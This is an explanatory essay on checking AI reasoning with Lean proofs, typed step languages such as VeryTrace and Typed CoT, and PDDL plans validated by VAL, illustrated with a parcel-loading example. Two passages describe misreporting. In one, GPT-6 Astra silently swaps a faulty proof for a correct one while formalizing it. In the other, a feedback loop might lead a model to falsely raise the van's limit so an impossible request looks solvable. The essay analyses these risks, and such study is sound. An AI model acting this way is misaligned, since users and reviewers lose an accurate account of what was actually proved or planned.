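In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level with formal solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most systems had moved to natural language by 2025. That year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with natural-language solutions, while Harmonic and ByteDance reached it with formal ones. Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems, using a separate solver for geometry.

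One argument for prose is that there is much less training data for Lean. Harmonic gives this as one reason for including informal reasoning in a system built around formal proof. Working in Lean also adds difficulties unrelated to the problem being solved. Kung and colleagues found that giving Gemini a correct English proof to translate barely helped when it had to write the Lean version in one attempt. Gemini's main difficulty was writing a long piece of Lean without a mistake.

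Prose also has an advantage when the system must find an answer as well as prove it. Many collections of Lean problems put the answer in the theorem, as the parcel example does, so the system only has to prove it. Liu, Yin and colleagues call this "Easy Mode" and study a "Hard Mode" that leaves the answer blank, so the system would have to find the number of parcel trips itself. In their system, a general model finds the answer in English, checks its reasoning for errors and inserts the answer into the Lean statement, which a specialized prover then tries to prove. If the answer is wrong, the statement can't be proved, so the English stage has to be reliable. On the problems they tested, general models found the right answer much more often than provers could prove it.

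The case for Lean is that it settles whether a proof is correct. Harmonic values this check as a fast and reliable training signal. Experts have to check a prose proof by reading it, which can take years. Kung and colleagues cite the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After four years of review, the referees were "99% certain" that the proof was right, and formally verifying it then took about a decade.

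Many systems use both languages because these arguments apply to different parts of the work. Prose currently seems better for finding a proof, and Lean for checking it. There is less agreement on how often to check. Aristotle runs Lean after every few tactics, so it detects an error almost at once but has to write Lean throughout. A system that works in prose until the end doesn't have to do this, but it may build a long argument on a false lemma.

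### When Lean entered the proofs of autumn 2026

In the main AI proofs of autumn 2026, the argument generally came first and Lean afterwards. The clearest case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they can break down, and published a written proof together with a version in Lean. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, quotes OpenAI's timing, which was about 88 hours from launch for its agents to reach the solution and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it with GPT-6 Astra.

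Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related equations for about a year with the help of language models. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Scientific American reports that they verified that proof in Lean too.

A Lean version made afterwards need not follow the original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The polynomial

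$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorization cannot be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This is the silent correction that Cornish and colleagues describe, on the scale of a whole proof.

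Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. In one lemma, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it reaches its bound through a different infinite sum. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that mathematicians still have to review the written proof, because the kernel has checked a different one.

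OpenAI followed the same order in October, when it released several hundred results on open problems. It explained in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results, of which 42% came with a complete Lean proof and only ten came with a summary of the model's reasoning.

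The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November looks like an exception, because it was published only in Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages.

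Even here, the ideas seem to have come in ordinary mathematical language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note on the search. Alpöge writes that he and Claude took two ideas from a much simpler setting and looked for a way to combine them in the real problem, and that Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps. He adds that they "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the Lean code records an argument they had found by other means.

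Lean allowed the community to confirm the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day, although nobody could yet explain the whole argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which was the only check that depended on human judgement about what the mathematics means. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, with no altered definition. Several independently written kernels then accepted the proof. This last check mattered because, as Maier notes, some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel.

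### A certificate more often than a native trace

In each of these cases, Lean certified that the proof was correct, which is little evidence of how the model found it. Outsiders cannot learn much more from other sources, because OpenAI has published only ten summaries of its model's reasoning, and the accounts of when Lean was used come from the developers.

Aristotle's search is the closest thing to a native trace in Lean. The model writes tactics, reads the resulting proof state and chooses its next tactics accordingly, so the Lean text is part of what it works from. But hidden English reasoning comes before each step. The finished proof also leaves out the failed branches of the search and the reasons for avoiding them, and Harmonic's software then shortens and tidies what remains.

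A finished proof may also contain steps it didn't need. In a sample of OpenAI's October proofs, Aryal found that 40% would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The kernel accepts a proof with or without such claims, and it also accepts an entirely different proof of the same theorem. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists a shortened version of the Riemann proof, dated five days after the original. Shortening a proof improves it as a certificate, but a trace rewritten afterwards would no longer be a record of the reasoning.

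Lean could become a native trace for more of this work if models learned to explore ideas in it as easily as in prose. For now, anyone who wants to know how a model arrived at a proof has to look outside the Lean code. Alpöge's 17 million lines contain no comments, but in his four-page note he credits Claude with one of the central ideas, a chain of constructions whose length is the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

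## Writing the trace as typed steps

A Lean proof must justify every inference, and a single syntax error can make Lean reject a correct argument. Typed step languages require only that each step follow a fixed form. The model gives the step a type, such as calculation or deduction, lists the earlier steps it relies on, and puts the result in a set place. A program can then check the parts this form makes explicit, usually the arithmetic and the references to earlier steps, without a complete proof.

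Typed steps are much easier than Lean for small models to write. Chen and colleagues, whose structured formal steps were mentioned earlier, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with rewards for verified steps. One version wrote full Lean proofs. The other wrote a short record for each step, with an identifier, its dependencies, the name of a logical rule and a conclusion in formal logic, and a prover checked each conclusion. Both versions answered more than 92% of the hard puzzles correctly. But when a language model judged the reasoning, it found both a correct answer and sound steps in 76% of cases for the records and 33% for Lean.

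### The four step types of VeryTrace

VeryTrace, the semi-formal language of Zhong and colleagues, uses one notation for mathematics, planning and everyday inference. It works on translated traces, though the prompt for the English trace already asks for small numbered steps with their premises. As mentioned earlier, another model first formalizes the problem without seeing this trace. The resulting context consists of the starting facts, the assumptions that hold throughout, the constraints, the starting values of the variables and the goal. The same model then receives the English trace in a separate call and converts it into steps of four types:

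- ASSUME brings in a premise from the context.
- COMPUTE assigns the value of an expression to a variable and records the result.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion by a named pattern, such as "if A then B; A; so B".
- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

Every step lists its premises by number, such as `fact_1` or `step_2`. A program first confirms that each step has the fields its type requires and that its premises come earlier in the trace, which rules out circular arguments. The program then evaluates the constraints that the translator wrote as expressions, and a model judges the rest. Some constraints must hold after every step, and others only at the end.

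The program then recomputes each COMPUTE step. For each DEDUCE step, a model receives the premises, the pattern and the claim, and checks whether the claim follows. A model also checks the ASSUME steps and whether the final answer follows from the earlier claims. If any check fails, the original model receives an error report identifying the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

### Catching a wrong sum

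Here is the faulty parcel trace from earlier, in which the model thinks that 12 + 9 = 20. The notation is that of VeryTrace, without some optional fields:

```json
{"context": {
   "initial_facts": [
     {"id": "fact_1", "content": "The parcels weigh 12, 7 and 9 kg."},
     {"id": "fact_2", "content": "The van can carry 20 kg at a time."}],
   "constraints": [
     {"id": "c1", "constraint_expr": "load <= limit", "scope": "invariant"}],
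   "initial_state": {"p1": 12, "p2": 7, "p3": 9, "limit": 20, "load": 0},
   "goal": "Find the fewest trips."},
 "steps": [
   {"inference_type": "compute", "premises": ["fact_1"],
    "claim": "The parcels weigh 28 kg together.",
    "compute_expr": "total = p1 + p2 + p3", "updates": {"total": 28}},
   {"inference_type": "deduce", "premises": ["step_1", "fact_2"],
    "claim": "One trip is not enough.",
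    "deduction_rule": "modus_ponens",
    "deduction_args": {
      "conditional": "If the total is over the limit, one trip is not enough.",
      "antecedent": "The total is over the limit.",
      "consequent": "One trip is not enough."}},
   {"inference_type": "compute", "premises": ["fact_1"],
    "claim": "The first and third parcels fit together.",
    "compute_expr": "load = p1 + p3", "updates": {"load": 20}},
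   {"inference_type": "compute", "premises": ["fact_1"],
    "claim": "The second parcel fits on another trip.",
    "compute_expr": "load = p2", "updates": {"load": 7}},
   {"inference_type": "conclude", "premises": ["step_2", "step_3", "step_4"],
    "claim": "Two trips are the fewest."}]}
```

The third step records a load of 20 kg, which passes the constraint check `load <= limit`. But when the program evaluates `p1 + p3`, it gets 21 and reports an error in step 3. If the model only changes 20 to 21, the trace then fails the constraint check. The model has to pair the parcels differently, for example with `load = p1 + p2`, which gives 19.

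The program reads the expressions but not the claims. Suppose the third step had the claim "The first and second parcels fit together" above the expression `p1 + p3`. If the sum were correct and within the limit, the step would pass, and the model that judges the conclusion would then treat the false claim as established.

The translation is another weak point. The context initially comes from the problem alone, but in the second call the translator adds any assumptions and constraints that it finds only in the trace. If the solving model had assumed that the van can carry 25 kg on short journeys, this could enter the context as an assumption, and only a model's judgement could prevent it. When Zhong and colleagues had a model rate translations of 400 planning traces from 1 to 10, the average was between 7 and 8, which on their scale means mostly faithful with minor omissions or additions.

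### Results in maths, planning and kinship

Zhong and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. AIME 2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. In LLM-BabyBench, the model plans a robot's path around obstacles on a grid, and in CLUTRR it works out how two people in a story are related. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy with an English trace alone, then with VeryTrace.

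| Model | AIME 2025 | LLM-BabyBench | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% → 27% | 9% → 36% | 37% → 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct | 53% → 80% | 40% → 78% | 27% → 49% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking | 83% → 90% | 60% → 89% | 36% → 70% |

The first two rows make the notation look more useful than it is, because Qwen3-Next-80B Thinking, the strongest of the three models, did all the extracting, translating and judging for the weaker ones. In the last row, Qwen checks its own work, and its AIME score rises from 25 to 27 problems. Chain-of-Verification, an older method in which a model writes questions to test its own draft, solved 26 and matched VeryTrace's 70% on CLUTRR. VeryTrace's clear advantage is in planning, where it reached 89% and Chain-of-Verification reached 70%.

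Planning suits the notation because the robot's position and direction change at every step, and VeryTrace records these changes. The program's checks account for only a small part of the planning gain. In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues kept the typed steps but had a model judge the constraints and calculations as well. This version solved 87% of the planning tasks, averaged over three grid sizes, although it did worse than the full system on the larger grids. On AIME it scored 83%, the same as without any verification. The planning gain could come from the explicit record of the robot's state or from having five chances to repair the plan, and these experiments do not separate the two.

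VeryTrace also returns its latest answer if the last attempt fails the checks, so its accuracy figures include answers whose traces it did not accept. Its checks are much less strict than a proof kernel's. On school maths solutions already labelled as correct or flawed, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

### Unit types and the typed graph

Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, takes the correspondence between proofs and programs that underlies Lean and applies a small part of it to arithmetic word problems. GPT-5 writes a short program in JSON with premises, operations and an answer, and gives each number a unit. Fixed software turns the program into readable lines. For the total weight of the parcels, they would look like this:

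```
Premise v1: 12 [kg]
Premise v2: 7 [kg]
Premise v3: 9 [kg]
t1: 12 + 7 = 19 [kg]
t2: 19 + 9 = 28 [kg]
Therefore: 28 [kg]
```

Each operation has a rule schema that fixes what it takes and returns. `Compute-Add`, for example, takes two numbers and returns a number. Under the unit rules, both numbers in an addition must have the same unit, a count multiplied by dollars gives dollars, and division by dollars is not allowed. There are operations for the four basic kinds of arithmetic and for summing a list, but not for comparisons. The language can therefore add up the parcels but cannot express that 28 kg is too much for the van.

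A checker builds a graph from the program, with one node for each value and one for each operation. Edges run from the inputs to the operation and from the operation to its result. In the example, 12 and 7 lead to t1, t1 and 9 lead to t2, and t2 leads to the answer. The checker leaves out operations that break a rule. If a path still runs from the premises to the answer, the answer has at least some connection to the numbers in the question.

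Perrier's general rule for accepting a trace is

$$\text{accept} \iff \text{Coverage} \ge \alpha \;\land\; \text{EVR} \ge \beta \;\land\; \text{PE} = 1$$

Coverage is the share of steps that appear in the graph. EVR, the evidence validity rate, is the share of steps whose inputs meet the conditions of their rule, and PE is 1 if the path exists. The experiments used two variants of this acceptance rule, which Perrier calls gates. The relaxed gate requires a path and an EVR of at least 0.30, so it can accept a trace in which most steps break their rules. The strict gate requires a path, an EVR of at least 0.80, consistent numbers, and valid units in at least 80% of the operations.

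The unit check can reject a correct answer. In one of Perrier's examples, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the question is how much he spends in total. The model labels 500 as dollars but mislabels 60 as a count, so the subtraction 500 − 60 breaks the unit rule. The strict gate rejects the trace, even though its answer, 940, is correct and the label is its only error. The relaxed gate accepts it.

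Type checking can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong step. In another example, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 berries and 67 loose ones. All three numbers have the unit "count", so a program that added the 6 clusters to the 67 berries would be well typed. The step 12 + 9 = 20 would also be well typed, since kilograms added to kilograms give kilograms. Only the strict gate, which requires consistent numbers, could catch this mistake.

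### What the 69.8% means

Perrier tested the method on 199 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. GPT-5 wrote several programs for each question. The system took the most common answer among the accepted programs and gave no answer if it accepted no programs. It scored 69.8% with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict gate, while GPT-5 scored 19.6% when it answered directly.

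The baseline had no reasoning trace, so the experiment compares working a problem out with answering at once. It does not show that typed steps are better than English ones, which might have brought the same gain or a larger one. Perrier's other figures suggest that much of the gain came from writing any working, since 64% of 1,200 programs had the right answer before any gate had removed the bad ones. However, Perrier also reports that a vote among all programs scored only 35.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 64%. And 1,200 is about twice what the stated three samples for each of 199 questions would produce, so these figures need some caution.

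Programs that passed the strict gate were right 92% of the time, compared with 42% for those that failed it. At least one program passed the relaxed gate on 140 questions, and judging by its overall scores, the system got 139 of them right. For the strict gate, it got 108 of 112 right. Nearly all the questions it failed to get right were therefore ones it declined to answer. This is useful to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, though a plain English trace with a good test of confidence might do the same.

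Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model by the same procedure, one to reason in English and the other to write steps that look like Python function calls, with a name, inputs and outputs. Across ten benchmarks, the English version averaged 59.1% and the structured version 59.9%. On GSM8K both scored about 91%, well above either of Perrier's gates, but they answered a different selection of questions and could not abstain.

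The two versions differed more on some individual tests than on average. The structured version was better at medical calculations with a given formula (84% against 76%) and worse on graduate-level science questions (34% against 38%). The two copies also learned from different example solutions, so a gap of less than one point in the average is weak evidence that the structure itself made a difference. The structure seems to have done almost no harm to the model's performance, but it did not make the model much better at reasoning either.

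### ORION's symbols and the missing checker

Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, use a symbolic notation mainly to save tokens. They call it Mentalese, after the philosophical hypothesis that people think in an inner symbolic language. Each step has the name of an operation, a colon and an expression. The parcel problem might become:

```
CALC: 12 + 7 + 9 = 28; CASE: 28 > 20; CALC: 12 + 7 = 19; ANS: 2
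```

No program in the training process checks whether a Mentalese trace is well typed or executable, although the definition of Mentalese requires both and the language looks more formal than VeryTrace. GPT-4.1 wrote the roughly 40,000 example traces with access to the correct answers, and the researchers removed 65 that were malformed. During reinforcement learning, a verifier compared only the final answer with the correct one, as is usual.

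One of the paper's sample traces shows an error that checks can miss. The question is how many students from three classes of 11, 8 and 9 are taking a contest, but the trace adds 991, 993, 995, 997 and 999, subtracts the total from 5,000 and gets 25. The arithmetic is correct but belongs to another problem. The mix-up may exist only in the printed example, but an arithmetic checker would also pass this trace. VeryTrace at least ties its steps to numbered facts from the question.

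The token savings are large, but the symbols may account for little of them. The model that Tanmay and colleagues started from solved 36% of the AIME 2024 problems, using about 7,000 tokens on each. After learning Mentalese from the examples, it used 126 tokens per problem and solved 1%. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for short correct answers then raised accuracy to 24% and token use to about 1,300. But in the sample responses produced after this training, the models reason in short English sentences again, with some algebra.

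These models also trained under a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens per response. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000, they tended to return to long English reasoning. The version trained with reinforcement learning without first learning Mentalese had a limit of 8,000 and solved 33% of the AIME problems with about 4,400 tokens. Since the limits differed, it is unclear how much of the extra saving came from learning Mentalese first and how much from the tighter limit.

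### How much stays in free text

Mentalese contains some ordinary English, though less than the other notations. Its operation names are meant to come from a fixed set, but the samples include `PANE_HEIGHT` and `WINDOW_SIDE`, which the model that wrote the samples made up for one problem about a window. These names help a reader, as descriptive variable names do in Python, but no rule defines their meaning. Mentalese also has no field for dependencies, so a checker could recompute the sums but would have to guess where each number came from.

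In Perrier's language, the model makes a small but important choice freely when it decides which numbers to take from the question and which units to give them. The type rules apply only after that. In the format that Leng and colleagues use, the inputs and outputs can be any text and the steps don't run, but the structure is still useful because a program can check it. In one task, the model has to apply a list of medical scoring rules to a patient's record, and a program can check whether the trace has one evaluation step for each rule. The count was wrong in 14% of the traces. These traces gave the right score 21% of the time, compared with 47% for the others.

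VeryTrace has free text in its claims, its explanations and the arguments of its DEDUCE steps. How much a program can check depends on the subject. For the Thinking model, the program did 81% of the calculation checks on AIME but only 11% of the constraint checks, and a model did the rest. In planning, the program did 62–71% of the calculation checks and 36–43% of the constraint checks. On CLUTRR, it did only 3% and 1%, so checking a kinship trace depends almost entirely on a model's judgement, even though the trace has the same fields as a maths trace.

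A solver can take over some of these judgements if the trace also includes knowledge that writers normally leave out. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model divides each step into context, explanation and conclusion. The explanation contains background facts such as "a father is a parent". Another model translates the step for a solver, which tests whether the context and explanation could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. The solver checks each step as soon as the model writes it, so the model can go back before building on a mistake.

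The solver cannot check whether the explanation is true, so a model still judges that. With this method, GPT-5-nano also left 10% of its steps unverified on artificially generated puzzles and 32% on the expert-written problems in FOLIO.

An unverified step matters only if the answer depends on it, and declared dependencies help show whether it does. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes a system that starts from the answer and follows the dependencies backwards, which separates the steps and premises that support the answer from the rest. In the parcel trace, this leads from the conclusion to step 2, the claim that one trip is not enough. Step 2 is the only DEDUCE step, and without it the trace would show that two trips are enough but not that two is the minimum. A translator could make this step easier to check by writing the comparison as a calculation, `one_trip = total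 <= limit`, which a program can evaluate to false.

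## Writing the trace in a planning language

VeryTrace had its clearest advantage in planning, where its notation records what changes with every action. Planning languages are designed to describe such changes exactly. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and solving it means finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998 so that planners, programs that search for these sequences, could compete on the same problems.

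### Objects, facts and actions

A PDDL description consists of two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the facts. For the parcels, the domain file could look like this:

```lisp
(define (domain parcels)
  (:requirements :typing :fluents)
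  (:types parcel)
  (:predicates (waiting ?p - parcel) (collected ?p - parcel))
  (:functions (weight ?p - parcel) (cargo) (limit) (trips))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - parcel)
    :precondition (and (waiting ?p)
                       (<= (+ (cargo) (weight ?p)) (limit)))
    :effect (and (not (waiting ?p)) (collected ?p)
                 (increase (cargo) (weight ?p))))
  (:action deliver
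    :parameters ()
    :precondition (> (cargo) 0)
    :effect (and (assign (cargo) 0) (increase (trips) 1))))
```

Here `?p` stands for any parcel, and `cargo` is the weight in the van. The van can load a parcel only if the parcel is waiting and the total stays within the limit. The action `deliver` empties the van and adds one to the number of trips.

The problem file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal:

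```lisp
(define (problem three-parcels)
  (:domain parcels)
  (:objects p12 p7 p9 - parcel)
  (:init (waiting p12) (waiting p7) (waiting p9)
         (= (weight p12) 12) (= (weight p7) 7) (= (weight p9) 9)
         (= (cargo) 0) (= (limit) 20) (= (trips) 0))
  (:goal (and (collected p12) (collected p7) (collected p9)
              (= (cargo) 0)))
  (:metric minimize (trips)))
```

In the goal state, the van has collected every parcel and is empty again. The last line specifies that the plan should use as few trips as possible. Numbers were added to PDDL later, and many planners handle only facts that are true or false.

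### Checking a plan action by action

A plan is a list of actions with the objects filled in. Starting from the initial state, a validator would work through a plan that takes the 12 and 7 kg parcels first like this:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `(load p12)` | p12 is waiting; 0 + 12 ≤ 20 | cargo 12, trips 0 |
| `(load p7)` | p7 is waiting; 12 + 7 ≤ 20 | cargo 19, trips 0 |
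| `(deliver)` | 19 > 0 | cargo 0, trips 1 |
| `(load p9)` | p9 is waiting; 0 + 9 ≤ 20 | cargo 9, trips 1 |
| `(deliver)` | 9 > 0 | cargo 0, trips 2 |

The van has now collected all three parcels and is empty, so the plan is valid. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the validator that most of this research uses. The validator runs from the command line with `validate domain.pddl problem.pddl plan.pddl`, as course slides from the University of Toronto show.

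Suppose the model miscalculates 12 + 9 as 20 and begins its plan with `(load p12)` and `(load p9)`. The first action brings the cargo to 12, but the second would bring it to 21, which exceeds the limit of 20, so VAL rejects the plan. By default VAL reports only the failure, but it can also name the failed action and give repair advice. For a failed comparison, it advises satisfying the comparison and lists the current values, here 12, 9 and 20, but does not suggest which action would do that. The plan contains no sums, so the model's arithmetic error appears only as an action that the van cannot carry out.

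The valid plan shows that two trips are enough, but not that one is too few, because VAL does not look for better plans. To find out whether one trip is enough, someone could add `(<= (trips) 1)` to the goal and have a planner try every possibility.

### Leaving the search to a planner

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote only the problem file. A human expert supplied the domain file, and the prompt contained one example problem with its PDDL version. The planner Fast Downward then searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the result into English. On 20 problems about rearranging stacked blocks, this succeeded 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw an example and planned by itself, it found a correct plan 30% of the time. Without the example, LLM+P solved nothing in any of the seven domains. In one attempt, GPT-4 made up a predicate, `empty`, and did not state that the bottom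 block was on the table.

Newer models are still better at describing a large problem than at solving it. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, gave three models block problems of increasing size. With 30 blocks, no model planned correctly more than 20% of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote problem files instead, the files were correct for up to 100 blocks. But the planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers compared the files with reference versions and counted a match as a success, even if the planner had not produced a plan.

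They also tested short descriptions that expand into much longer PDDL files, such as a sentence that numbers the children in a sandwich-serving problem from 1 to 100 instead of listing each one. The difficulty was then writing out every fact, and the models usually did better when they wrote a short Python program to generate the file.

A planner can find that a file has no solution, but not that it describes the wrong problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem in which a model left out a connection between two places. The file followed the grammar, but no truck could move. Their system sends the planner's diagnosis back to the model, which adds the connection. This is reasonable in their tests, where every original problem has a solution. But if a user asked for something impossible,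 such as delivering all three parcels in one trip, the same loop could lead a model to make the file solvable by falsely raising the van's limit to 28 kg.

### Having the model write the plan

The model can also do the search and leave only the checking to a program. Models did this badly for years, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report a large improvement in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of objects. Each model received the PDDL files, two examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plan.

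The researchers also replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. This makes no difference to a planner. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model or planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
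| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the main tracks of the 2023 competition. Gemini's lead of 11 problems is small and uneven. Gemini solved far more problems about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies (44 against 23) but far fewer about coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31). The planners also had only 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and they often finish in seconds on a single processor core.

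Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains by their structure even with random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain why it still did so well. The study covers only problems with true-or-false facts where any valid plan is acceptable. This excludes the parcel problem, which involves weights and requires the fewest trips.

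In these tests the plan is closer to a certificate than to a native trace, because the models reasoned before writing it, even though the prompt asked for the plan alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

Acting step by step can be harder for a model than submitting a whole plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older, mostly smaller models on 50 problems in English and checked their actions against PDDL files the models could not see. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable problems when the model submitted a complete plan, but only 40% when it acted through tools and one impossible action ended the attempt. Acting through tools was no harder in principle, since an agent could have planned everything first and then carried out the plan, but the agents mostly acted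 without checking the current state.

Ten of the problems had no solution, and the models identified them as unsolvable in under 10% of attempts. A validator is little help here, because rejecting every plan a model proposes does not prove that no valid plan exists.

### Having the model write every state

A plan lists only actions, so a reader has to work out what is true after each one. The model can instead write the state before and after every action. One step for the parcels might look like this:

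```
State:  (collected p12) (waiting p7) (waiting p9), cargo 12
Action: (load p7)
Check:  p7 is waiting; 12 + 7 = 19, within the limit
State:  (collected p12) (collected p7) (waiting p9), cargo 19
```

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to write such traces, though only with true-or-false facts. For these, a program can calculate each new state from the old one:

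$$s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i)$$

The new state consists of the old facts, minus those that action aᵢ deletes, plus those it adds. The training method compares this with the state the model wrote and counts the facts that appear in only one of them. If the model's only error was leaving in `(waiting p7)`, the count would be one.

The training had two phases. The model first learned from correct and faulty plans with explanations. It then wrote its own traces, VAL checked them, and the researchers trained the model on the results for up to 15 rounds. They compared feedback that marked an action only as valid or invalid with feedback that also gave the reason. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 100 problems per domain:

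| Domain | Before training | First phase only | Valid/invalid feedback | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 28% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Blocks with renamed symbols | 1% | 32% | 49% | 64% |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 11% | 23% | 72% | 79% |

The reasons helped most where the names gave no clues. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing the states, because no version received the same feedback on plans without states. It also doesn't show that the model uses the states it writes. Other researchers have studied that question with models trained on search traces in mazes.

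The explanations in the training data can also contain mistakes. One printed example correctly rejects a plan for stacking block a on b and b on c, then recommends putting a on b first and picking up b next. The domain file forbids picking up b while a is on top of it. VAL would have rejected these steps in a formal plan, but they were part of the English explanation, which VAL does not check.

A validator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on example plans. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that obeyed the rules but missed the goal 0.1, an impossible action −0.1, and unreadable output 0. In the ten domains the model had trained on, 78% of its plans were valid. In two new domains, neither this model nor any version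 trained only on examples solved any of 500 problems. Their plans mostly obeyed the preconditions but looped without reaching the goal. This small model learned which actions were legal much better than it learned how to reach an unfamiliar goal.

### Hierarchies and temporal logic

A hierarchical task network describes how to break a large task into smaller ones. For the parcels, one rule could split delivering everything into making one trip and then delivering the rest. The planner applies such rules until only basic actions remain. If it keeps the breakdown, a reader can see that `(load p7)` belongs to the first trip. An ordinary PDDL plan is a flat list of actions, so it doesn't show this grouping.

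Linear temporal logic describes which sequences of states are acceptable. For example,

$$\Box\,(\mathit{cargo} \le 20) \;\land\; \Diamond\,\mathit{collected}(p9)$$

means that the cargo never exceeds 20 kg and that the van collects the 9 kg parcel at some point. This suits conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as one delivery having to come before another. It can also describe the actions themselves. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), models wrote formulas for how the environment changes as well as for the initial state, the goal and the constraints.

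This logic deals with the order of events, not how long they last. PDDL has a separate extension for actions that take time, and VAL can check that required conditions hold throughout those actions. Howey and colleagues used VAL for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while several activities drew power.

### What a valid plan leaves open

VAL checks a plan only against the two PDDL files. If a model writes the domain file and leaves out the weight limit, VAL will miss an overloaded van, just as Z3 would. LLM+P and the tests by Corrêa and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model a finished domain file. A model that plans for a new warehouse or office may have to write its own, and then a valid plan is only one that agrees with the model's account of what the actions do.

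Errors in the problem file are just as hard to see. In *Planetarium* (2024), GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote files that looked valid 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files were correct translations.

Feedback can improve domain files too. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) reports gains from checking known plans and from landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet along the way. Whoever supplies this feedback still has to know how the actions really work. Some goals can't be written in the files, and Howey and colleagues mention political, ambiguous and secret ones.

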